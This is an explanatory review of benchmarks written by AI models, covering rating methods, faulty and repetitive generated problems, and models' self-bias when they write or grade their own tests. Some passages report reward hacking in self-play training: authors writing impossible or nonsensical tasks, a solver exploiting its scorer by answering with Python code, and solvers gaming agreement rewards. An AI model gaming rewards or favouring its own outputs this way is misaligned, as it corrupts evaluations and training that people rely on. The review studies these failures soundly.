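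To estimate the noise in the ratings, Xu and colleagues resampled the problems each model wrote 10,000 times and recalculated the ratings. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each model, and comparing the intervals gives its best and worst possible ranks. These were 5.05 places apart on average, out of 19, so a typical model could occupy any of about six places. GPT-5.4 mini at high effort, for example, could be anywhere from fourth to twelfth. The method is cautious because it assumes the least favourable case for every rival at once. But it only accounts for noise from the choice of problems, and a different group of contestants would have written a different kind of test.

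### TrueSkill in SKATE

In SKATE, Gould and colleagues treat each question as a set of matches between pairs of models and rate the models with TrueSkill, a system designed for competitive games. All six models answer every question, so the researchers could also have compared their accuracy. TrueSkill keeps an estimate of each player's skill, which starts at 25, and the uncertainty of that estimate, which starts at 25/3. An expected result mainly reduces the uncertainty, while a surprising one raises the skill estimate of the player that did better than expected and lowers that of the other.

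Gould and colleagues define a win in two ways. In the relative version, the model with the higher share of right answers wins, unless the shares differ by less than 5 percentage points, which is a draw. In the absolute version, a model passes if its share is above 55%, and a pass beats a fail. If one model is right 80% of the time and another 60%, the first wins under relative scoring, but they draw under absolute scoring because both passed. If the shares are 56% and 54%, the models draw under relative scoring, but the first wins under absolute scoring because only it passed.

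Relative scoring discards less information, so, as expected, it separated the models more clearly. But it also counts a lot of noise as wins. SKATE stops sampling when the standard error of each share falls just below 0.05, so the difference between two shares has a standard error of about 0.07. Two equally good models would then differ by more than 0.05, enough to produce a winner, almost half the time. These false wins go in both directions and should roughly cancel over many questions. The final uncertainties are harder to trust, because the six scores on each question yield 15 pairwise results that are not independent.

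Sonnet 4 finished well ahead in the main game with an estimated rating of 30.7, followed by Sonnet 3.5 at 25.7. Haiku 3.5 came last at 21.7. This rating gives no direct credit for writing good questions. Gould and colleagues measure that separately, as the opponents' average failure rate on a model's questions. Four of the six models were about equally good at asking and answering. Sonnet 4 was better at answering, and Haiku 3.5 was better at asking. However, Haiku could not reliably answer any of its own questions, and MathDuels would have capped the credit for those.

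### Weaker authors, stronger solvers

A test is more useful if it can rank models better than the ones that wrote it. To test whether SKATE can do this, Gould and colleagues first ran a game with the four weaker models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Haiku 3 and Haiku 3.5), then gave the questions to Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. The questions separated the two Sonnet models and left the order of the other four largely unchanged. The ranking stayed much the same when the Sonnet models joined the game and wrote questions too. Adding them in the opposite order made no difference either.

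Because the sandbox supplies the answers, the model that writes the questions doesn't need to predict which ones will be difficult for a stronger model, as long as some are difficult for one of the two models being compared. The result is encouraging, but it involves only one pair of models from a single developer. The method would also fail for a pair so strong that both answered every question correctly.

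### What a rating can show about progress

Adding 2 to every ability and every difficulty in the Rasch model leaves s − d, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. If next year's models are all much better and write correspondingly harder problems, their results could look exactly like this year's. The contest would still rank the models, but it would not show that they had improved.

The software therefore needs a rule for placing the scale. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) mentions two common rules, making all the ratings sum to zero and fixing one model's rating. Under the first rule, the other models' ratings rise when a weak model joins, because the total must stay at zero. MathDuels uses the second rule and fixes the rating of Grok 4.1 Fast. Its ratings can show progress from one contest to the next, but only while the same version of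 that model keeps competing with the same settings.

An anchor becomes less useful as the other models improve. Suppose that in a later contest all 500 problems are equally hard, and the anchor solves two of them. If it had solved four by luck, its odds of success would have doubled, and every other model's rating would be 120 points lower. It would be safer to keep several old models of different strengths as anchors, and to add a new one before the oldest can solve almost none of the problems.

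Keeping some old problems also makes ratings comparable across contests. But if those problems leak, the fit would overestimate the ability of new models.

### Cycles

Ratings place all the models on a single line, so they can't represent results in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) explains when Elo ratings can describe a set of results. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the ratings can fit exactly only if A beats C about 84% of the time. Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating and predicts that each has an even chance against the others, although the winner of every match is certain.

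Balduzzi and colleagues tested Elo on three Go programs that earlier research had found to form a cycle. One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The researchers then gave each program two extra numbers to describe which opponents it does well against. This version predicted the right favourite in all three pairings, but its results no longer reduce to a simple ranking.

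Some of this loss is unavoidable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that a table of results for n players contains n(n − 1)/2 separate probabilities, while ratings have only n − 1 free values. For 19 models, 18 numbers have to summarise 171 probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model is the formula behind Elo, and the Rasch model applies the same formula to solvers and problems.

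Cycles also occur when a language model judges which of two answers is better. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the judge's bias towards answers in a certain position was part of the cause. A common shortcut is to compare every model with one fixed baseline, but the ranking then depends on the choice of baseline. Rankings agreed better with human rankings when every model played every other model.

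In a contest with fixed answers, the equivalent problem is that models have different strengths. Under the Rasch model, the same problems are hard for every solver, so two AI models of similar ability should have similar chances on every problem. In SKATE, Gemini 2.0 Flash finished just behind Sonnet 3.5, but it always answered one question about a program's output correctly, while Sonnet 3.5 almost never did. A single rating hides such differences, which may be what a user most needs to know.

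### Near-duplicate tasks

Suppose a test has 50 geometry problems and 50 algebra problems. Model A solves all the geometry and none of the algebra, and model B does the reverse, so both score 50%. If an author adds 30 slight variations on one geometry problem, A's score rises to 62% and B's falls to 38%. The Rasch model doesn't correct this, because it counts each variation as new evidence. The variations also make the result look more certain than it is.

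Copies of a contestant have the same effect. In an example by Balduzzi and colleagues, three players, A, B and C, form a perfect cycle, and each has the same average result. If a second copy of C is added, B ranks first because it beats both copies.

Their remedy, called Nash averaging, treats evaluation as a game. One player chooses a mix of models to maximize the score, and the other chooses a mix of tasks to minimize it. At the equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its mix. Each model's rating is its average score on the equilibrium mix of tasks. In the geometry and algebra example, the task player puts half its weight on each subject however many copies there are, because extra copies give it no new way to lower the score, so both models stay at 50%.

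Balduzzi and colleagues applied this method to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied with the best programs, although programs had seemed to be ahead. The researchers suggest that the collection contained too many games that suit programs. The tie is less informative than it sounds, because the method gives the same score to every player in the winning mix.

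In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to language models with a three-player game. Two players choose competing models, and the third chooses a prompt and scores when it separates the models. They tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts by adding copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its Elo rank fell sharply with 250 copies, but it stayed first in the game's ranking even with 500 copies. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers, which may have helped it reach first place, but this doesn't explain why only its Elo rank fell.

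Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which new models were optimized for the highest Elo rating and new prompts were those that best separated the existing models. Over time, both models and prompts concentrated on a single skill. Repeatedly selecting tasks that separate models well can therefore narrow a generated test set without anyone intending it.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a rating method for games with any number of players and proves that adding exact copies of a task does not change the ratings. The proof does not cover near-copies, which are more common than exact copies among generated tasks, but Liu and colleagues found that their own rankings changed only gradually when near-copies were added.

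*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging may judge models on just a few tasks, even when results on many are available. Nash averaging also gives researchers no way to make important tasks count for more. Faulty tasks are also a risk in generated test sets. If no model can solve a broken problem, the task player in Nash averaging can put all its weight on that problem, and every model ties at zero. The three-player game avoids this because a prompt that every model fails doesn't separate them. But a problem with a wrong reference answer could still get a lot of weight if it happened to split the strong models.

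The results can also change abruptly. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a related method that, instead of ranking models, divides weight among a group of models that no rival can beat on average. In one example, English speakers prefer model 1 to both its rivals, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. Model 1 gets about half the weight if 49% of users are English speakers, and all of it if 51% are. Khalaf and colleagues instead choose the mix of models that does best for the least satisfied group. On LMArena leaderboard votes grouped by language, the original method selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while theirs selected four models.

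Such jumps are a serious drawback for a generated set, because its mix of tasks depends largely on what the AI models happened to write. It is probably better to remove near-copies first, then fit a simple statistical model such as Rasch and report the ratings separately for each subject.

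## Why many generated problems are too easy, faulty or alike

In MathDuels, Xu and colleagues told the models that they were in a contest and asked them for hard problems. Yet 39% of the valid problems, or about 218 of 559, were solved by every other contestant.

The problems that every solver got right took 18 attempts each, the same as any others, and used nearly 4,000 of the contest's 10,062 attempts. They don't change the solvers' ranking, because every solver gains one success. They affect only their authors' ratings, which they lower. At this rate, an author has to write about 49 problems to get 30 that at least one solver fails.

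Problems that almost everyone solves are only slightly more useful than problems that everyone solves. In the Rasch model, one attempt gives p(1 − p) units of information about a solver's ability, where p is the solver's chance of success. That is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so about five of the easier problems give as much information as one of the harder ones.

### How authors misjudge difficulty

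In MathDuels, models write all their problems before any model attempts them, so they get no feedback when problems meant to be hard are too easy.

The models that write questions in SKATE do see their own scores on earlier questions, but Gould and colleagues found that at first they too misjudged difficulty. Three wrote questions that were too easy for themselves, and three wrote questions that were too hard. Haiku 3.5 never wrote a question it could answer reliably.

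A likely reason is that writing a tangled program takes much less skill than working out what it prints. A model can add a loop in one line, and that line may add dozens of steps to trace by hand. The sandbox runs the program to get the answer, so the model never has to trace it. Having the model attempt its own question several times before submitting it would show how hard the question is for that model, but would also tilt the set towards questions that model is good at.

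In mathematics, models that write problems also seem to treat advanced vocabulary as a sign of difficulty. GPT-5.2 did this with its topology problem, which proved far easier than its short colouring question.

Two algebra problems show a similar contrast between authors. Grok 4.20, the lowest-rated author, asked for the degree of a number field built from 91st roots of unity. The field combines two smaller ones, of degrees 3 and 6, and the answer is their product, 18. Every model solved it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest-rated author, asked how many different groups of order 2024 have all their elements of odd order in the commutator subgroup, the part of a group generated by its failures to commute. Only 8 of 19 models found the answer, 15. (The total of 19 suggests that Xu and colleagues count the author as well.)

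The method isn't obvious from Gemini's wording. Since 2024 is 8 × 11 × 23, each such group consists of a group of order 8 acting on cyclic groups of orders 11 and 23. The condition means that some element of the group of order 8 reverses the cyclic group of order 11, and some element reverses the one of order 23. The five groups of order 8 allow 1, 5, 2, 5 and 2 essentially different ways to do this, 15 in total. Each step is standard, but the solver has to see that the question is about reversals before starting to count.

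Xu and colleagues chose these examples to make a point, so the examples illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is. The averages by subject fit it loosely. Solvers did worst in discrete mathematics, at 82.5%, and best in probability and statistics, at 92.2%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of problem that models write in each subject rather than to the subjects themselves. In probability, the models mostly reused familiar techniques. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, asked about the order in which Kings, Queens and Jacks appear in a shuffled deck. The other 40 cards don't matter, and ignoring them leaves a routine calculation. Every model solved this problem too. When a model builds a problem around a technique it knows well, the other models probably know that technique well too.

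### Stronger models as authors

Better models may write harder problems, and Xu and colleagues argue that this will keep MathDuels from saturating. Of the problems written by the newcomers, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.6% were failed by at least one of the three earlier leaders (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5), compared with 8.0% of the problems written by other models.

Although the published count of 275 newcomer problems doesn't fit the main contest, the percentage may still be right. If the verifier excluded two of the newcomers' 60 problems, 16 failures out of 58 would round to 27.6%, as would 76 out of 275. Even with 58 problems, the margin of error runs from about 18% to 40%, well above 8.0%.

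The comparison is less favourable to newer models in general than it looks, because the other 17 authors include many weak ones and most of the increase probably comes from one unusually good author, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its author rating is 197 points above GPT-5.2's, while GPT-5.4's is only 46 points above that of GPT-5.2, its predecessor. The three earlier leaders had no failures on 92% of the older contestants' problems and 72% of the newcomers', so about nine in ten problems overall did not help rank them.

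How well a model answers questions is a poor guide to how well it writes them. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and ten models answered them. The rank correlation between answering well and designing good tests was about 0.37. With only six models writing questions, that is compatible with no relationship. Most of the six were also small, cheap models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

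A different project of the same name, *BenchBench* (2026), tested stronger models. According to a published summary, only GPT-5.2 wrote tests that were both solvable and hard for leading models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the best solvers, but their tasks were either too easy or impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash was a weaker solver but a better author. The summary gives no scores or numbers of runs, so the order of the models may be partly due to chance. Still, its finding that some strong solvers write poor tests agrees with MathDuels, where GPT-5.4 was the best solver but not the best author.

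### Hard problems and broken ones

When a model generates problems only to defeat solvers, a faulty problem works as well as a hard one and is much easier to write. Suppose 5 of 100 generated problems are faulty, and a solver fails 10% of the sound ones and 90% of the faulty ones. It will fail about 9.5 sound problems and 4.5 faulty ones, so about a third of its failures come from faults. If a better solver fails only 1% of the sound problems but still fails 90% of the faulty ones, more than 80% of its failures come from faults, even though the problems are the same.

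Curated benchmarks also contain faulty problems, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. But an author model may have an incentive to add faults, unlike people who write a benchmark.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows what such an incentive can produce. One small model both wrote instructions and followed them. A separate model scored the responses, and the small model's reward for writing instructions rose as the average score fell. After 500 rounds, it wrote a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it wrote an instruction to "follow these steps" to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a 12-litre scuba tank, but listed no steps. After 1,500, it wrote a request for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters.

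Some of Kuba and colleagues' training runs ended in what they call "adversarial nonsense". The solver also learned to exploit the scoring model, often by answering most requests with Python code. To fix this, they added a quality score from 0 to 7 that rewards clear instructions as well as helpful responses. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. But the original version of the same model assigns this score, so it can only catch the kinds of nonsense that version can detect.

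Zheng and colleagues looked for a link between faulty questions and poor measurement. They removed 1,776 of 16,669 questions (10.7%) for problems such as ambiguity or a wrong reference answer. For each remaining question with a definite answer, they calculated its discrimination, the correlation between getting that question right and doing well on the rest. A negative value means weaker models did better on the question than stronger ones, often a sign that the reference answer is wrong.

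| Author | Questions removed | Average discrimination of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

Across the six author models, the correlation between faults and discrimination is −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests that look hard are invalid or ambiguous. They may well be right, but the correlation is weak support because it depends almost entirely on GPT-5 mini. Without that model, it is only about −0.15.

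### Rewarding authors in self-play training

Training makes these faults worse because it reinforces whatever earns a reward for the model that writes the problems. Many training systems therefore reward that model for tasks of medium difficulty, which also teach the solver the most. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), for example, a single model learns to write coding tasks for itself that "maximize learnability".

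R-Zero has the solver answer each question several times and finds p, the share of its most common answer. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives the author's reward as

1 − 2 |p − 1/2|

The reward is 1 when half the answers agree, 0.5 when 25% or 75% agree, and 0 when all agree. It needs no reference answer, but it measures agreement rather than correctness. If a question has two sensible readings, the solver may split evenly between them, and the author then gets the full reward. The author gets nothing for a question that would have exposed a mistake the solver makes every time.

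*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes a system that instead rewards problem-writing models when several solvers disagree. This is closer to what a test needs, because solvers disagree on problems that separate stronger solvers from weaker ones, but they also disagree on ambiguous questions.

Labels can also become less reliable as tasks get harder. *J-Zero* trains a judge on pairs of answers, assuming that the solver's answer to a task is better than the task author's. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers, it agreed with these labels in 87.9% of decided cases at first, but in only about 66% later. They attribute the decline to harder tasks, on which both answers were poor. In the same experiments, R-Zero, which treats the solver's most common answer as correct, reached its best benchmark scores after two rounds, and its scores then fell.

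Where a program can check the answers, the reward can be stricter. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model on theorems in Lean. The solver tries each new theorem eight times. The problem generator gets no credit for difficulty if all eight attempts fail or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. Otherwise the credit is one minus the solve rate, so a theorem with one successful proof in eight earns 0.875. This rule gives no reward for false statements, because they can't be proved. It also gives none for true theorems that are too hard for the current solver, though a test of stronger models would need such theorems.

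Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, put validity before difficulty. Their author writes planning problems, such as how a factory should divide its time between products, together with code to solve them. Separate optimisation software then works out the best possible result. The reward multiplies three numbers:

- validity, which is 0 if the software can't find a best result and 1 if it can;
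- correctness, which is 1 if the author's own code finds that result and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't;
- structure, which is higher when the constraints interact, and which follows the kind of problem that the solver currently finds moderately difficult.

Because the numbers are multiplied, complexity cannot make up for an invalid problem. In the paper's tests, this reward trained the model better than one based on the solve rate.

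#### What happens without a check

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good reward can replace a check on the tasks. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write Python programs and predict their output. The check runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs succeed and print the same output. Pu and colleagues varied the rewards and switched the check on or off. They repeated the experiment in a tiny language of their own with 15 operations, in which every valid program produces a single whole number.

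The author always earned more when the solver did badly, whether the solver's answers were compared with the program's true output or with the output the author had claimed. The solver earned a reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts. Accuracy before training was about 14% in Python and 53% in the small language, and the table gives the accuracy after training.

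| Basis of author's reward | Basis of solver's reward | Python, with check | Python, no check | Small language, with check | Small language, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| True output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |
| Claimed output | True output | – | 0.6% | – | 58% |

The model learned under every reward that Pu and colleagues tried when the check was in place, but without the check its Python accuracy fell almost to zero, even when both rewards used the true output.

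The cause of the collapse depended on the solver's reward. A solver rewarded for agreement can get the maximum reward by giving the same answer on every attempt, right or wrong. A solver rewarded for true outputs can't gain this way, but the unchecked Python programs increasingly printed things that changed from run to run, such as the order of items in a set, so correct reasoning often went unrewarded. The small language has no such programs, and solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed close to their starting level there.

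A few bad tasks did less harm. Python accuracy was still 65% when the check let through 20% of the programs it should have rejected, but accuracy fell to 0.4% when the check let through 40%. This collapse did not show in a broader average over several tests, which was 33%, still slightly above its starting value of 31%.

SKATE's check is weaker. SKATE prompts models to write programs that always give the same output, but the rule Gould and colleagues describe requires only that a program run without error. Running every program twice would take little extra compute and catch many of those whose output varies.

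Strict conditions also reduce the supply of tasks. Late in Pu and colleagues' training with the full check, fewer than 1% of the author model's tasks entered the training pool. They attribute this more to the requirement that tasks match the solver's level than to the check itself. Anyone generating test problems that must be both sound and hard for strong models should likewise expect to discard most of them.

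### Many versions of the same problem

Problems can pass every check and still be nearly useless because they resemble one another. Bailey and colleagues found this when they removed the Guide from their system. The Guide is a model that scores each new theorem for clarity and for relevance to a theorem the solver has not yet proved. Without it, the part of the system that writes theorems still earned rewards for provable theorems of suitable difficulty. But more than 80% of its theorems came to have conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the theorems the researchers wanted to prove. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

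Each of these theorems was a legitimate problem, and the author produced many more that the solver could prove. Yet the solver made less progress on the original theorems without the Guide. It would eventually prove an estimated 65.5% of them, compared with 67.1% with the Guide. The difference is small but larger than the 1.1 points that the researchers regard as uncertain. Stringing alternatives together probably makes a theorem harder by adding cases to search through, without requiring new mathematics.

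Once a model that writes problems finds a pattern that earns reward, training favours repeating it, much as attackers trained against one target often settle on a single tactic. Models can repeat themselves even without such training, because the same prompt tends to produce the same few ideas. Researchers mostly use three remedies for this repetition.

SKATE relies on a similarity threshold to filter out questions that are too alike. Gould and colleagues describe groups of similar questions that it finds, such as short programs that turn the letters of a word like "hello" into numbers or counts, and functions that call themselves while changing a global variable. They say that the rule mostly removes obvious near-duplicates, and that newer models may need a different threshold.

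J-Zero uses a cluster penalty from R-Zero. It groups the tasks in a batch by their shared sequences of words and subtracts from each task's reward an amount proportional to the size of its group. Suppose a batch has 100 tasks, the penalty has a weight of 1, and the solver's average score on two of the tasks is 0.3, so that each would earn 0.7 before the penalty. If one is in a group of 40, it earns 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the other is in a group of its own, it earns 0.7 − 0.01 = 0.69. The author can still repeat itself, but each repetition lowers the reward for every task in the group.

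Because the penalty depends on wording, an author can avoid it by changing the story. "How far does a train travel in three hours at 60 km/h?" and "A pump moves 60 litres an hour. How much does it move in three hours?" share few phrases but require the same multiplication. A penalty within each batch also doesn't stop an author from reusing an idea in the next batch.

Assigning topics in advance, such as the six areas in MathDuels, spreads the questions across a subject. Zheng and colleagues' system draws up an outline of topics from an existing benchmark, sets a quota for each, and asks for more questions wherever a model writes too few. Jiang and colleagues show the model a changing selection of earlier problems so that it doesn't keep writing about, for example, factories with three constraints. Even with assigned topics, a model can write the same kind of question within each one, as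 the MathDuels probability problems show.

The best way to start a test set is probably to assign topics and use a similarity check to remove repeats. The check should compare problems from all the models together, not each model's problems separately as in SKATE. People should probably also read some of the problems, since Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions after looking through the problems from a long trial run and noting what was wrong with them.

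None of these methods can find a subject that every model neglects, because similarity checks and cluster penalties compare only the questions that exist. If ten models all write about recursion, the methods can't show whether recursion makes up most of the field or is just a topic the models tend to choose. Models do seem to share habits like this. In SKATE they kept to programming puzzles, and in *BenchBench*, the project that tested GPT-5.5, they all wrote similar office tasks, such as checking expense claims against company policy.

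A contest can reveal a weakness that all its solvers share only if one of its questions tests for it. Gould and colleagues show a SKATE question on which every competitor scored zero. Guessing among the four options would have scored about 25%, so the models were probably making a mistake rather than guessing.

Gould and colleagues acknowledge that all the models in a game could share such a blind spot, and suggest giving authors a range of outside questions as starting points. That would widen the test set, but only towards subjects that those questions cover.

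## Why a model scores higher on a test it wrote

A model tends to do better on a test it wrote than on other tests, even though it usually has no memory of writing the questions. SKATE counts a model's answers to its own questions in its ranking, while MathDuels does not.

To measure this self-bias, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, first divide a model's score on a test by the average score of a group of reference models, which corrects for the test's difficulty. They do this for the model's own test and for a human-made test of the same ability, and subtract the second ratio from the first:

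self-bias = (model's score ÷ reference average, on its own test) − (model's score ÷ reference average, on the human-made test)

Suppose model A scores 60% on its own test, where the reference models average 50%, a ratio of 1.20. On a human-made test, A scores 77% and the reference models average 70%, a ratio of 1.10. A's self-bias is the difference between the ratios, 0.10, even though its raw score was lower on its own test. Without the bias, A would have scored 55% on its own test.

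In the experiment, seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote one test of mathematics and one of language understanding, and all seven took every test. The human-made tests were MATH and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

Some of the seven models had probably seen the human-made questions in training. A statistical check flagged two models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. A leak raises a model's ratio on the human-made test, which is subtracted, so it makes that model's self-bias look smaller and the others' look larger. It shouldn't affect the averages, because the seven models are also the reference group, and their ratios on any one test must average exactly 1 whether or not questions leaked. The figure of 0.103 therefore means that the models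 scored, on average, about 10% above the group's mean on the tests they wrote.

### Mistakes that the author repeats

Yuan and colleagues examined three possible causes by changing one part of a test at a time. To test the effect of wording, they had each model rephrase the human-made questions and kept the human answers. To test the effect of topic choice, they used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of people to reword each model's questions and supply the answers. To test the effect of wrong reference answers, often called wrong labels, they kept the human-made questions and had each model supply the answers.

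| Cause | Mathematics | Share | Language understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers | 0.092 | 67% | 0.055 | 80% |
| Choice of topic | 0.025 | 18% | 0.008 | 11% |
| Wording | 0.021 | 15% | 0.006 | 9% |

The three effects overlap, so they add up to more than the self-bias itself. The sums are 0.137 in mathematics and 0.068 in language understanding, and the shares are percentages of those sums. The share for wrong answers may be too high, because the models were answering questions that people had chosen. A model that mostly writes questions it can answer will make fewer mistakes in its own answer key.

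Wrong reference answers favor the model that wrote them because it tends to repeat its mistakes when it takes the test. Suppose model A writes 100 questions and gives the wrong reference answer to 12 of them. When it takes the test, it repeats 9 of those mistakes and answers everything else correctly. It gets credit for the 9 repeated mistakes and loses credit only for the 3 it corrects, so it scores 97%. Model B answers all 100 questions correctly but loses credit on the 12 with wrong reference answers, so it scores 88%.

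Yuan and colleagues also prove that models score at least as high, on average, with their own answer keys as with keys drawn from the whole group. If a model gives answer y with probability p(y), two of its attempts agree with probability Σp(y)². Suppose model A answers X 80% of the time and Y 20%, while model B answers X 30% of the time and Y 70%. A agrees with itself 68% of the time and B agrees with itself 58% of the time, but they agree with each other only 38% of the time. The advantage grows the more the models' answer probabilities differ. The result holds only on average, so a model that answers erratically may match a steadier model's key better than its own.

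A test can also inflate the scores of models related to the one that wrote it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the key to a multiple-choice test and compared the resulting scores with the true ones. Models weaker than the one that supplied the key scored too high, especially those from the same developer. Stronger models scored too low, because they lost credit whenever they were right and the key was wrong.

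### Self-bias without an answer key

Translation tests have no answer key for the test's writer to get wrong, because a translation has no single right answer. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) still reports self-bias in these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo). All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text graded the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best.

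| Translator | Average rank on Gemini's test | On GPT's test | On Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model ranked itself first. Claude did so by the widest margin, although both of the others ranked it last.

In this study, self-bias is a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests, so a more negative number means more self-favouring. Claude's self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2, or −0.550. This measure probably exaggerates self-favouring, because the other two models also favour themselves on their own tests, which pushes the model being measured down the rankings there.

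To separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of grading it, the researchers had an independent translation-scoring model, MetricX-QE, grade the translations. They also had the three models grade translations of human-written texts.

| What the model does | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only writes the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Only grades | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
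| Writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models favoured themselves more when they both wrote and graded the test than when they only wrote it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound each other. That fits Claude's results, but Gemini and GPT showed more bias when they only graded than when they did both. The comparison is rough because the grading-only test used different texts, but it gives no reason to think the two biases simply add together.

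#### How alike a model's texts are

A model that only writes the texts can still gain an advantage if those texts suit its habits. The researchers looked for such habits with chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short runs of characters two texts share. They compared each text with the five most similar texts by the same model and the five most similar by each of the others. In Bemba, GPT's texts scored 37.8 against one another but about 32 against Gemini's and Claude's. Gemini's and Claude's texts also scored higher against texts by the same model than against the other models' texts, by about 2 to 4 points.

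The prompts called for a variety of topics, lengths and styles, but models that are weak in a language still seem to use a few familiar patterns, which they probably translate better than other models do.

In the extreme case, the text breaks down into repetition. This happened in over a fifth of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones repeats the same word dozens of times, yet Gemini translated it into a normal English sentence. When the models translated Gemini's repetitive Bemba texts, 81% of Gemini's translations were still repetitive, compared with 87% of GPT's and 95% of Claude's. This gives Gemini a small advantage on its own texts, but it can't explain Claude's self-bias, since Claude wrote no repetitive texts.

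When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, each model's texts were no longer clearly more similar to one another than to other models' texts, and self-bias stayed within about 0.15 of zero. But better command of the language doesn't always remove the bias. In a separate test with open-ended chat prompts, GPT's self-bias was nearly the same in English (−0.205) as in Bemba (−0.218), although the other two models had almost none in English.

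The models may also have written texts that they could already translate. When they had to supply their own English translation with each text, the independent scorer gave the contestants' translations of those texts higher scores. But self-bias was about as large when the models wrote only the texts, so this cannot be the main cause.

### Who decides what counts as right

Yuan and colleagues trace most self-bias to wrong reference answers, but the translation tests had no reference answers. These findings are compatible if a model's main advantage on its own test comes from deciding which answers count as right. It does this by writing the answer key in a mathematics test and by grading the answers in a translation test. In both studies, this mattered more than writing the questions. Wrong reference answers contributed more to the bias than topic and wording combined in the first study,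 and all three models showed more bias as graders than as question writers in the second. The size of the bias can't be compared across the studies because one measures ratios of scores and the other measures ranks.

The type of task determines which advantages remain:

| What decides whether an answer is right | Typical tasks | How the author can still gain |
|---|---|---|
| The author's reference answer | Mathematics, multiple choice | Repeated mistakes, topic, wording |
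| The author's own grading | Translation, essays, advice | Preference for its own answers, topic, wording |
| A separate grader | Translation, essays, advice | Topic, wording, a grader that shares its preferences |
| Running code | Program output, games | Topic, wording |

### When favouring oneself is the aim

SKATE belongs in the last row, and its prompt encourages models to write questions that only they can answer. To test whether they did, Gould and colleagues kept a question only if the model that wrote it answered it correctly more than 55% of the time, which excluded all of Haiku 3.5's questions. Four of the other five models did best on their own questions, and the fifth, Sonnet 3.5, came close.

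The filter alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose an author model and its rival can each solve 50 of 100 questions, and their successes are independent. If the researchers keep only the 50 that the author can solve, the author will score 100% and the rival about 50%, even if the author didn't aim the questions at its own strengths. The result shows that each of these models can find questions that suit it by writing many and discarding those it fails. It is weak evidence that the models know their own strengths when they write. A better test would apply the same filter to questions by other authors. If Sonnet 4 gained as much on the GPT-4o questions it could answer as on its own, its skill as an author would not have contributed to its advantage.

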